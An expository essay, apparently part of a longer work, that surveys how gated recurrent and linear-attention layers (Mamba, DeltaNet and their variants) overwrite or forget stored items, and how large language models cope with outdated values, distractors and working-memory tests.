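Linear attention computes keys, values and queries as ordinary attention does, but adds all the pairs into a single matrix W instead of storing them separately. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, compare several such layers in a common notation. In slightly simplified form, the basic one is

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = W_t q_t

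The product v kᵀ is a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with it. But if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles to each other. Any further key overlaps with earlier ones, so reading one item also returns a share of the others.

With n random keys and values of similar size, the error is about √(n/d) times as large as the correct value. For d = 64, the error is half as large as the correct value with 16 items, equally large with 64, and about three times as large with 640. Softmax attention avoids this overload, but a fixed-size layer has to remove some items to keep the rest readable.

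### Why the update has to depend on the input

In the simplest state-space layers, the update is the same at every step. For a single number h,

h_t = a × h_(t−1) + b × x_t

so after t steps the input x_s has the weight a^(t−s) × b. This weight depends on how long ago the input arrived and on nothing else.

Selective copying shows why that is a problem. With B as the blank, the strings `D B B C` and `B B D C` both require the output `D C`. When C arrives, D is three steps old in the first string and one step old in the second. A rule that finds D by its age in one string finds a blank in the other. Even if blanks add nothing to the state, D fades by a different amount in each string. A gate that closes on blanks solves the problem because both strings then produce the same final state.

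Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *mGRADE*, tested this difference with small networks. Theirs has a gate that depends on the input, and they compared it with a recurrent network with fixed updates and with a convolutional network, which computes fixed weighted sums over a window of past inputs:

| Network | Flip-flop, sparse strings | Selective copying |
|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent gate | 99.6% | 87.1% |
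| Fixed updates | 88.5% | 16.7% |
| Convolution only | 60.6% | 20.4% |

The limit applies to a single layer, and a network can partly get around it with other operations between layers. H3, an earlier design with fixed updates but multiplicative gates around them, reached 57.0% on selective copying.

### How Mamba skips a token

Mamba makes the update depend on the input through a step size, Δ. Gu and Dao start from an equation for continuous time, h′ = A h + B x, and convert it into steps of length Δ:

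Ā = exp(ΔA)

B̄ = (ΔA)^(−1) × (exp(ΔA) − 1) × ΔB

h_t = Ā × h_(t−1) + B̄ × x_t

Take one state entry with A = −1 and B = 1. Then Ā = e^(−Δ) and B̄ = 1 − e^(−Δ). Mamba computes the step size from the current token as Δ = ln(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the token's features plus an offset. Substituting this gives e^(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^z), which is 1 − σ(z), so the update becomes

h_t = (1 − σ(z)) × h_(t−1) + σ(z) × x_t

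This is the pair of gates from the GRU, except that z depends only on the input and not on the previous state. With z = −10, the step is so short that the layer keeps 99.995% of the old content and adds almost nothing from the token. After 100 such tokens, 99.5% of the old content is left. With z = 5, the layer replaces 99.3% of the old content.

In this simple case, the layer cannot store a new input without losing old content. In the full layer, however, B also depends on the token, so the layer can erase without writing if Δ is large and B is near zero. Each channel also has several state entries, which fade at different rates because their values of A differ.

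*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) measured which of these entries carry the signal in trained Mamba models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active entries changed with the text, mainly because of B, and the step size Δ accounted for almost none of the change. The models may still skip inputs by using a small Δ, since that weakens the write to all entries of a channel together and would hardly affect which of them carries the most signal.

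### Decay and the delta rule

A matrix memory can forget in two ways. Suppose it holds a patient's blood pressure of 120 under the key (1, 0) and pulse of 80 under the key (0, 1). The values are single numbers, so the matrix W is the pair (120, 80). Now a new blood pressure of 128 arrives.

| Update | Stored blood pressure | Stored pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | 248 | 80 |
| Decay by 0.5, then add | 188 | 40 |
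| Decay by 0, then add | 128 | 0 |
| Delta rule | 128 | 80 |

Decay multiplies everything in the memory by the same number, so clearing the old blood pressure also clears the pulse. The delta rule first reads what the memory holds under the new key, here 120, and then adds only the difference, 8. A gate β between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction the layer makes:

W_t = W_(t−1) + β_t × (v_t − W_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

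DeltaNet, a layer with this rule, can update a key–value list directly, unlike the bookmark model. The correction is exact only if the keys don't overlap. If the pulse had the key (0.6, 0.8) instead, changing the blood pressure from 120 to 128 would also raise the pulse reading from 80 to 84.8.

DeltaNet's weakness is that it can erase only along one direction per token. When the patient leaves and the next one arrives, a layer with keys of 64 numbers would need up to 64 well-chosen tokens to empty its memory. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate α for this purpose:

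W_t = α_t × W_(t−1) + β_t × (v_t − α_t × W_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

With α = 1, the layer is DeltaNet, and with α = 0, it clears the entire memory before writing. When α is between 0 and 1, the layer weakens every stored item a little while correcting one of them.

Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single α with a separate decay for each channel, meaning each entry of the keys. If D_t is a diagonal matrix of these decays,

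W_t = W_(t−1) D_t + β_t × (v_t − W_(t−1) D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

In the example, a decay of 1 would keep the blood pressure and a decay of 0 would drop the pulse, without a new value for either. This works neatly only because each item has its own channel. In a trained network, an item's key usually spreads over many channels, so the decay acts on groups of features rather than individual items.

The same β still controls both how much the layer removes and how much it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 has a separate gate for each, again with one value per channel. Cerruti and colleagues trained these designs at 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss in their comparison and Gated DeltaNet trained fastest, but loss on ordinary text is weak evidence of whether a layer removes the right items.

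### Representing a flip-flop at any length

Layers that only decay can already handle a flip-flop. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that two state-space layers are enough for strings of any length, even with limited numerical precision. The first layer remembers the latest instruction. The second uses it to decide whether the next bit replaces the stored one. For the string `w 0 i 1 r`, it works like this:

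| Token | Latest instruction (first layer) | Forget gate (second layer) | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | 1 | none |
| 0 | w | 0 | 0 |
| i | i | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | i | 1 | 0 |
| r | r | 1 | 0 |

Each write replaces the previous one, so the network never has to search for the latest. This avoids the conflict between content and position that causes trouble in ordinary attention. The construction uses gates of exactly 0 and 1. Mamba's formula only approaches these values, but limited-precision arithmetic can round its results to them.

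A small one-layer Mamba network also learned a solution through training. On the data of Liu and colleagues, it reached zero errors on both ordinary and sparse strings after about 1,400 steps, compared with about 500 for the LSTM. Sarrof and colleagues think one layer was enough because Mamba also contains a short convolution, which gives each token access to the few tokens before it.

They also proved that if the gates cannot be negative, as in Mamba, no such network can track whether the number of 1s in a string of any length is odd or even. Each 1 has to flip the stored bit, which a gate of −1 could do by reversing the sign of the state. With gates between 0 and 1, a long run of 1s instead pushes the output toward a constant.

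### Adding an "undo" instruction

In an ordinary flip-flop, a write can safely destroy the previous bit. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, added an instruction that makes this a mistake. "Undo" cancels the latest write that is still in force and brings back the bit before it:

| Instruction | Bits in force, oldest first |
|---|---|
| write 1 | 1 |
| write 0 | 1 0 |
| write 1 | 1 0 1 |
| undo | 1 0 |
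| read | answer: 0 |

Layers with a fixed-size memory can undo writes if there is a limit on how many writes can be waiting to be undone. One layer tracks the current depth by counting writes minus undos, and the next stores the bit at each depth separately. Sarrof and colleagues proved that two state-space layers can track nested brackets this way. Zhou assumed the result also holds for Mamba-2, which has only one decay per head, but nobody has proved it.

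Zhou trained very small Mamba-2 networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if every read was right:

| Task | Layers | Up to 50 tokens | 51–100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flip-flop | 1 | 100% | 96.25% |
| Ordinary flip-flop | 2 | 100% | 99.05% |
| With undo | 1 | 95.95% | 79.10% |
| With undo | 2 | 98.55% | 87.35% |

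In a harder test within the training length, the network received 11 writes in a row, then ten undos, and had to report the first bit. The two-layer network was right 41.10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou concludes that the network stored the older bits but did not retrieve them, and instead flipped its current bit at each undo. That would give the right answer after `write 1, write 0, undo` but not after `write 1, write 1, undo`. The evidence for this shortcut is limited, since only 38% of a set of correctly answered strings showed signs of it. The shortcut also doesn't explain the score of 41%. Ten flips return a bit to its original value, so a network that only flipped would report the last bit written, which would match the first bit 50% of the time if the bits are random.

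In the experiment, networks that were perfect at overwriting did not learn to reverse an overwrite reliably. The experiment used a single seed and no Transformer for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the problem is specific to Mamba-2.

### Gates that read the state

Unlike an LSTM's gates, Mamba's step size leaves out the previous state, and the reason is speed. If the gates depend only on the inputs, each step is a fixed operation of the form h → a × h + b. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

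h → (a₂ × a₁) × h + (a₂ × b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine thousands of steps in parallel. A gate that reads the state prevents this, because the computer has to know the state before it can calculate the gate. The delta rule also reads the memory, but only linearly, so the computer can still combine its steps in parallel.

In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) measured how much this restriction hurts performance. They compared three versions of a recurrent layer, with a gate that depended on the input, the state, or both. One of their tasks was the induction-head task, in which a trigger token appears twice and the network has to recall the token that followed its first appearance. As with a "write" in the flip-flop task, whether the network should store a token depends on the token before it.

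They proved that a layer whose state is a single number can solve this task for any vocabulary and any length if its gate depends on the state. The trigger raises the state to a high value, which opens the gate for the next token. Storing that token lowers the state, which nearly closes the gate. If the gate depends only on the input, a one-number layer with the usual limits on its gates fails even with a vocabulary of three tokens and strings of five tokens.

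In the experiments, each feature had a state of eight numbers. The induction strings had 128 tokens, and the selective copying strings had five items among 100 blanks. These are the average scores over three seeds, with and without a trainable offset in the gate:

| Gate depends on | Induction, no offset | Induction, offset | Copying, no offset | Copying, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 76.5% |
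| State | 83.6% | 32.7% | 9.0% | 27.5% |
| Both | 99.6% | 99.5% | 88.1% | 97.2% |

In selective copying, each token shows whether it is a blank, so the input is a more useful signal than the state. But a gate that reads both did even better, perhaps because it can account for what is already stored.

Adding an offset lowered the state-reading gate's score on the induction task from 83.6% to 32.7%. This is a training problem, because an offset can be zero and so cannot make the layer less capable. When Zattra and colleagues first trained without the offset and added it afterwards, the score rose to 99.4%.

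In these tests, Mamba's recurrent core scored 2.0% on induction and 64.8% on copying. The researchers had removed the convolution and the other layers, which can supply the missing context, so these scores don't measure what a complete Mamba network can do. Gu and Dao report that complete Mamba networks solve induction tasks easily. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) also proves that a suitably constructed state-space network can do selective copying with any chosen probability of success below 1.

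### Which gates help with which distractors

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, compared complete networks of about 70 to 90 million parameters. (Younes Bouhadjar also wrote the thesis on the bookmark model.) Their sequences follow an artificial grammar in which the same visible symbol can stand for up to 40 hidden states, and the network has to name the right one from the context. They then added distractors:

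- In Task 1 there are none.
- In Task 2, random noise separates the symbols. Training used up to ten noise tokens per gap and testing always used ten.
- In Task 3, the distractors are ordinary symbols that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. They followed 10% of the symbols in training and every symbol in testing.
- Task 4 is the same as Task 2 but with gaps of up to 100 noise tokens in testing.

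A network can recognise the noise in Task 2 from the token alone. In Task 3 it has to know the grammar and its current place in it. These are the average accuracies over four runs:

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87% | 76% | 57% |
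| Gated DeltaProduct | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| Transformer | 86% | 77% | 67% |

Gated linear attention has a decay gate for each channel but no delta rule. Gated DeltaProduct makes several delta-rule corrections per token.

The clearest result comes from comparing DeltaNet with Gated DeltaNet, which adds a gate that can clear the whole memory. The gate raised accuracy by 22 to 37 points, even though DeltaNet could already replace individual items. The grammar has no explicit keys to update, so correcting one key at a time is probably less useful here than in a key–value list.

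Bouhadjar and colleagues also suggest that a network should write more when it forgets more, based on the weak results of gated linear attention, especially on Task 3. Mamba links writing to forgetting in this way, while gated linear attention controls the two separately. But the models also differed in memory size, which could explain much of the gap. In the largest configuration, Mamba-2's state had about 332,000 numbers per layer, and gated linear attention's had 52,000. Gated DeltaNet's state was also twice as large as DeltaNet's, although that seems unlikely to account for such a large improvement.

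The Transformer had the best average on Task 3, but its results varied by seven points between runs, so it may not be better than the two Mamba networks. It did worst on Task 4, where its accuracy fell almost to chance as the gaps grew. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct kept the most accuracy. A network that ignores distractors well in gaps of ten tokens may therefore do it poorly in longer gaps.

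### The Tasklets benchmark

Tasklets, a benchmark that Zuhri and colleagues published in November 2026, covers more architectures with much smaller networks. It tests 24 of them on 16 tasks, including selective copying, noisy recall and flip-flops, and most of the networks have 150,000 to 200,000 parameters.

On the recall tasks, attention did best and some delta-rule networks came close. Most networks that only decay their memory struggled, as did the LSTM and the GRU. Results were similar on the copying tasks, where Transformers and several delta-rule networks did better than the state-space networks. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that the delta rule helps because it manages key–value pairs directly. On the formal-language tasks, which include flip-flops, most architectures learned what they are theoretically capable of.

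The benchmark's version of selective copying requires a much larger memory, which may explain why the ranking on copying seems to contradict Mamba's reputation for solving the task. About 30% of the benchmark's 128 source tokens are distractors, so the network has to reproduce about 90 items, compared with five in Zattra and colleagues' experiment. Most of the delta-rule networks have keys of 32 numbers in each head, so each head has room for 32 fully separate items. A network can therefore score low because it ran out of room, even if it ignored every distractor.

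The benchmark also doesn't measure how reliably a network learns. Zuhri and colleagues trained each architecture on each task at three learning rates, using the same seed, and reported the run with the lowest validation loss. If results vary between seeds as much as they did in the flip-flop experiments, small differences in the ranking mean little.

### Networks that never learn to forget

A forget gate doesn't help if the network can do well in training without closing it. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest model retrieved a five-digit passkey almost perfectly from texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was near the end.

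That last detail is surprising because a memory that fades should lose old items first and keep recent ones. If even recent items become unreadable, the likely cause is too much old material still in the state. The gates support this explanation. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads examined still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, they would take nearly two million tokens to lose half of it.

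Chen and colleagues attribute this to a state that is too large for the training texts. If the state can hold everything in 8,000 tokens, keeping it all does no harm in training, and the network never has to learn what to discard. They trained another model from scratch on 512-token texts and tested it along the way. Early in training, it could find passkeys in longer texts. As training went on, it got better within 512 tokens and worse beyond them, so the additional training removed its ability to forget.

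They then trained models with different state sizes and text lengths. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss over a million tokens never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. The minimum training length needed to learn this grew in proportion to the size of the state. Without longer training texts, a larger state can therefore make a model worse on long inputs.

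Two remedies worked without further training. The first multiplies every forget gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. Because the 0.9999 factor applies at every token, it leaves 44% of an item after 8,192 tokens and 4% after 32,768. This remedy improved predictions on long texts but made them somewhat worse on short ones, because the model also stored new tokens more weakly.

The second remedy removes old tokens exactly. In Mamba-2, the state is a sum of contributions from all earlier tokens, each multiplied by the gates that came after it. To keep only the last r tokens, the software subtracts what is left of the state from r steps ago:

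windowed state = h_t − (α_(t−r+1) × … × α_t) × h_(t−r)

This sliding window also limited the damage on long texts, but it drops everything older than r tokens, important or not.

Training on longer texts lets the model learn for itself what to keep. After such training, the 370-million-parameter model found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. The longest text in which a model could do this grew exponentially with the size of its state. But a passkey stands out from filler, so we can infer little from this result about how long the model could keep track of many similar items.

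The bookmark model did the opposite on the Scratch Pad task: it overwrote, probably because that was the simplest strategy there. For a language model with a large state, keeping everything is easier than overwriting.

### Combining fixed-size memory with attention

Many recent language models contain both kinds of layer. A few attention layers store every token, and the fixed-size layers between them save memory and computation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to find out how many attention layers are necessary. They tested six kinds of fixed-size layer, in different proportions to attention layers, in models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

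The proportion of attention layers hardly affected scores on ordinary language tests but greatly affected recall. On RULER, the larger models without attention layers scored between about 10% and 35%, while a full Transformer scored about 42%. With one attention layer for every three fixed-size ones, most mixed designs came close to or passed the Transformer. Wang and colleagues recommend one for every three to six, which cuts the memory for keys and values to between a quarter and a seventh of the Transformer's.

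The type of fixed-size layer still mattered. Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2, a design with input-dependent decay, gave the best recall. RetNet, which fades its memory at a fixed rate, had almost none, even with attention layers added. This fits the other evidence for input-dependent gates, but the researchers did not test each feature separately. They also attribute the weaker recall of gated linear attention to an update that only adds, although their own equation for it includes a decay gate.

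RULER mainly tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. It tests much less whether the model can drop a value that a later one replaces. The attention layers in a mixed model still store every outdated value, so adding them improves recall, but the model must again choose the newest value.

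## Large language models told to ignore or forget part of their input

The networks in the earlier experiments were trained on the task they were later tested on, but a large language model usually is not. It learns to predict text in general and then to follow instructions, and a user tells it in an ordinary sentence what to disregard. In the Ignore task, the marker for "leave this out" always looks the same, so a network can learn a fixed response to it. In a prompt, "forget the earlier values" is more text and does not directly control a gate. Whether it weakens the influence of earlier text depends on what the model learned in training.

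Researchers also have less evidence, because they test one finished model instead of many trained from different random seeds, and with commercial models they usually see only the answers.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Early tests examined whether models could ignore irrelevant information. For example, in the problem "Anna buys 5 apples and then 3 more. Her brother is 12. How many apples does Anna have?", the answer is 8 and the brother's age is a distractor. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of the models of that time fell dramatically. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. We can't infer from these results how often a 2026 model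 would make the same mistake.

Later work has moved from irrelevant to outdated information, which is harder to ignore because it was once correct. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian et al., 2026) introduces 2,000 dialogues in which a model has to disregard some of what it read and keep the rest. The paper reports that advanced models did well when there was nothing to forget but struggled when there was.

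### A stream of updates

The best-known test of this kind is Wang and Sun's, which interleaves updates to 46 keys. The prompt names the keys both before and after the updates. Wang and Sun finished testing on May 5, 2025. Their 2026 revision lists 35 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or early 2025.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of n, the number of updates per key:

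accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂ n

Accuracy falls by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubles. In sample data on Wang and Sun's project page, GPT-4.1's accuracy is 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400, a loss of about 11 points per doubling between 12 and 400. The larger models declined more slowly, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had reached zero by 400 updates. Among open models, size predicted how well a model resisted old values, but the length of text it could accept did not.

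Wang and Sun are only partly right to argue that the search itself is easy because the answer is always the last value of its key. When updates to 46 keys arrive in random order, the last values are scattered over roughly the last 200 pairs, and the model has to rule out any later update to the same key. When Wang and Sun grouped the updates by key, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some number of updates and then suddenly collapsed.

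Another test kept the stream the same size and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with 46, so the length of the input can't explain the drop. This is puzzling, because a model that looked up each key separately should be as accurate on the 46th as on the second. Something about reporting many keys at once makes each one harder to get right.

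Wang and Sun attribute all of these declines to a single limited resource, comparable to human working memory. Their evidence includes a test that made values longer by joining words together. Every model's accuracy fell below 40% when values went from one word to ten. A simpler explanation for that result is that longer values give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model copies each word correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a ten-word value entirely right only 35% of the time.

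The comparison with people is also loose. People's recall levels off in the psychological experiments, but a person who read 18,400 pairs once, without notes, could hardly report 46 current values.

### Which wrong value comes back

In the original version of the study, the models' wrong answers changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, models tended to return a value from just before the current one. With more, they returned older values. With the most updates, they returned many of the earliest values and also more values that had never appeared.

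Other studies agree that old values cause most of the errors, but they disagree about which old values. Guo and colleagues examined 333 failures of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on a simpler task with one changing variable. In 331 of them, the model returned an old value of that variable, and it returned the most recent old value disproportionately often.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found that models were biased toward early values when there were few updates. Of 9,753 wrong answers to questions about the latest value, 56% gave an older value of the same key, 43% gave no value, and less than 1% gave an invented value. More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

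### The first value against the last

Chattaraj and Raj tested whether old items disturb new ones (proactive interference) more than new items disturb old ones (retroactive interference). They gave 39 models streams with 46 keys and 3 to 300 values per key. Using the same streams in both conditions, the models had to report the first value of each key in one and the last value in the other.

Every model was more accurate on the first values than on the last. Average accuracy for first values was 94% with 3 values per key, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. For last values, it fell from 94% to 3% over the same range. In comparable experiments with people, new items usually interfere with memory of old ones more than the reverse, though this depends on the details of the test.

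They summarised each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which can reach about 188:

| Model | Year of release | First values | Last values |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 139.6 | 131.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5, in the last row, reached 91% of the maximum on last values, so a steep decline is not inevitable in a large language model. The reasoning models in the sample, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were better than the others at first values but not at last values.

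I would not rely on the finer details. GPT-5's score of 186.4 is too high for its reported accuracy of 38% on first values at 300 per key, because even with perfect accuracy at every lower level, the usual way of computing the area gives about 182. Five other models also share a score of exactly 162.5.

The conclusion that size helps with first values but not with last ones depends on guesses about the sizes of commercial models, and the list of sizes includes the same 2.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5 nano as for GPT-5.

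The main result may also be confounded. The streams seem to begin with 46 pairs, one per key, and only then mix the updates. If so, the first values are all in those 46 pairs, while the last values are scattered over about 200, so the first values would be easier to find whichever direction of interference is stronger. Chattaraj and Raj suspect that attention favours early tokens, as Liu and colleagues did for flip-flops, but they did not look inside any model.

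### What "forget" does in a prompt

When people are told to forget some items, those items interfere less afterwards. Wang and Sun tried to get the same benefit for language models by inserting a sentence such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream of updates. In other versions, they asked the model to pay close attention to what followed, announced that a new session was starting, or had the model first describe where the answers would be.

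None of these helped much. The instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates per key, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Models could correctly explain that the task required the last values and still not return them. The instruction also changed the errors, which clustered on the values just before it. This may be because the instruction repeats the key's name, which gives attention another match right next to those old values.

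A fake exchange worked much better. About 120 updates before the end, Wang and Sun inserted a question about all the keys, an invented answer from the assistant, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates. With this exchange and 150 updates per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well as it did with 30 to 45 updates without it. Models train on many conversations in which a new message starts a new task, so their training may include more boundaries like this than instructions to forget.

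Even so, the old values kept much of their influence. Only about 2.6 updates per key came after the fake exchange, so if the model had disregarded everything earlier, it should have done about as well as on a stream with three updates per key, except on the roughly 7% of keys that had no later update. A complete reset would also be unsuitable for many real tasks, since it discards information that is still valid.

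Guo and colleagues got a larger effect by labelling a single old value. In their dialogues, a user changes a preference, for example from visual learning to reading, and later mentions the old one again shortly before the question. They varied that later mention and the question, and measured how often the model gave the current preference:

| Later mention of the old preference | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
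|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 12.3% | 79.7% |
| Marked as "no longer current" | 62.5% | 98.5% |
| Replaced by neutral text | 62.3% | 95.0% |
| Ambiguous, but the question explains that such mentions are not updates | 7.3% | 88.7% |

Marking the old value as outdated worked at least as well as leaving it out. Some answers originally counted as errors were arguably valid, because a reader could take an ambiguous mention as a return to the old preference. Explaining the rule in the question helped GPT-4o but not Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also remained sensitive to position. Its share of old-value answers rose from 15% to 37% when Guo and colleagues moved a clearly labelled old value closer to the question, while GPT-4o gave none in either position.

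These results are less contradictory than they look, because Wang and Sun's instruction had to cancel dozens of values for each of 46 keys, while Guo and colleagues' label had to cancel one.

Training a model to forget on request may not remove anything either. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes models that learned to withhold particular facts they knew from training when a prompt asked them to. The models still produced the answer internally and replaced it only in the last layer.

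*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) reports that prompting models to be forgetful was not enough alone to make them forget as people do. Similar material barely interfered with their recall, and large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro were too accurate to resemble people. The models reached human-like overall accuracy only when a mechanism restricted their memory.

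### Entangled items

A model with the whole text available might fail because it attends to the wrong item or misreads the right one. Researchers have examined this with the n-back task, in which a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n positions earlier. In the 2-back version, the final t in `r t k t` is a match. The final t in `t r k t` is a lure, meaning a letter that repeats at the wrong distance, in this case three positions.

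Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a two-layer Transformer can learn working-memory tasks perfectly. However, a varied set of pretrained language models got worse as the number of items grew, and their errors leaned toward recent items. These models encoded several items in overlapping patterns of activity rather than simply copying the relevant one from the context, so correct recall required suppressing the irrelevant items. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

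In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) compared the two explanations directly in 15 older open models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024) families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In the 2-back task, the typical model wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures, which were letters that matched the one next to the right position, but to only 4% of other non-matching letters.

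When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads were usually on the right letter, and they attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of misses. Information about position was also available, since a probe could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, but the models' answers barely distinguished the two.

Gong then changed the models' internal signals and measured the effect on d′, the distance between a model's average responses to matches and non-matches, divided by their spread. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the typical model scored 0.91 on the 4-back task.

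| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove one direction, as Xiong and colleagues did | +0.11 |
| Halve the information about which letter each distractor was | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the target letter | −1.54 |

Weakening the distractors helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n, but sharpening attention did little. According to Gong, sharpening barely changes a head that already attends mostly to the right letter, while many other heads still add information about the distractors.

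To weaken every letter except the target, Gong had to know which letter was the target, and leaving it intact may have pointed the model to it. The large gain is therefore an upper estimate of what the model could achieve by suppressing distractors itself. The repeat of Xiong and colleagues' method confirms that the effect exists, but at about a fifth of the size.

When a model fell for a lure, its attention heads put more weight on a neighbouring position than on the target in 91% to 96% of cases. The heads attend to the matching letter, which on those trials is the lure.

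This helps reconcile Gong's results with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that attention itself is misdirected when values change. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly. Searching an updated list by content finds every old value as well as the current one.

Guo and colleagues corrected many of these errors without retraining by manually raising the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and lowering those of the old values. The gates and masks in newer attention designs make similar adjustments automatically. The manual changes raised accuracy from 42% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B. The method depends on a separate program that can already identify the current value. For Qwen2.5-3B, repeating that value before the question worked even better,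 with 99% accuracy.

### Large storage, weak control

A different line of research credits language models with better working memory than people have. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models from 2024 a set of standard psychological tests, with 30 wordings of each prompt. These are some of the scores, with rough estimates for people:

| Test | Range of the six models | People |
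|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation Span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading Span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, each in two sizes. They scored far above humans on the span tests, but none reached the human score on 2-back.

The models also did worse than people on tests of control. One was the flanker task, in which the right response depends only on the middle letter of a string such as `C C C B C C C`. Another was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70% to 80% right, and every model scored well below that.

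One version of the card-sorting prompt explained a good strategy and told the models to ignore all messages except the most recent ones, but the models still performed below the human level.

Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did better on the flanker task but not on card sorting. In card sorting, the cards arrive one at a time over a long dialogue, so old feedback accumulates, while each flanker string is a separate problem.

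A model can do well on tests of storage and poorly on tests of control because the tests require different things. A person hears each digit once and has to remember it, whereas the model still has every digit in its context, like a person allowed to look at the page. The span tests also require recalling every stored item at the end. The sums in Operation Span interrupt the list, but they look different from the items to recall and never replace them.

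In n-back, the relevant letter changes at every step, and the same letter may occur at several distances. In card sorting, feedback about an old rule looks just like feedback about the new one. A larger memory doesn't help with either problem, and may add more items that compete with the relevant one.

Backward recall is an intermediate case, since none of the input goes out of date but the model has to rearrange it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* found the same split in 15 frontier models, which repeated digits almost perfectly in order but very badly in reverse.

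### Tests on newer models

Error rates from 2025 do not carry over to the models of 2026. Guo and colleagues published a closely related test in September 2026. One record, such as the room for a meeting, changes repeatedly, and the model has to give its current value. A late message also mentions an old value and marks it as obsolete. With 256 old values and 36 scenarios, the models answered as follows:

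| Model | Year of release | Written reasoning | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | None | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | None | 3 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | One sentence | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Yes | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Yes | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | Yes | 34 | 2 |

GPT-4o answered all 36 questions correctly when the earlier values were absent, so those values caused its failures. The newer models had largely overcome this problem, though a model that answers all 36 correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 8%.

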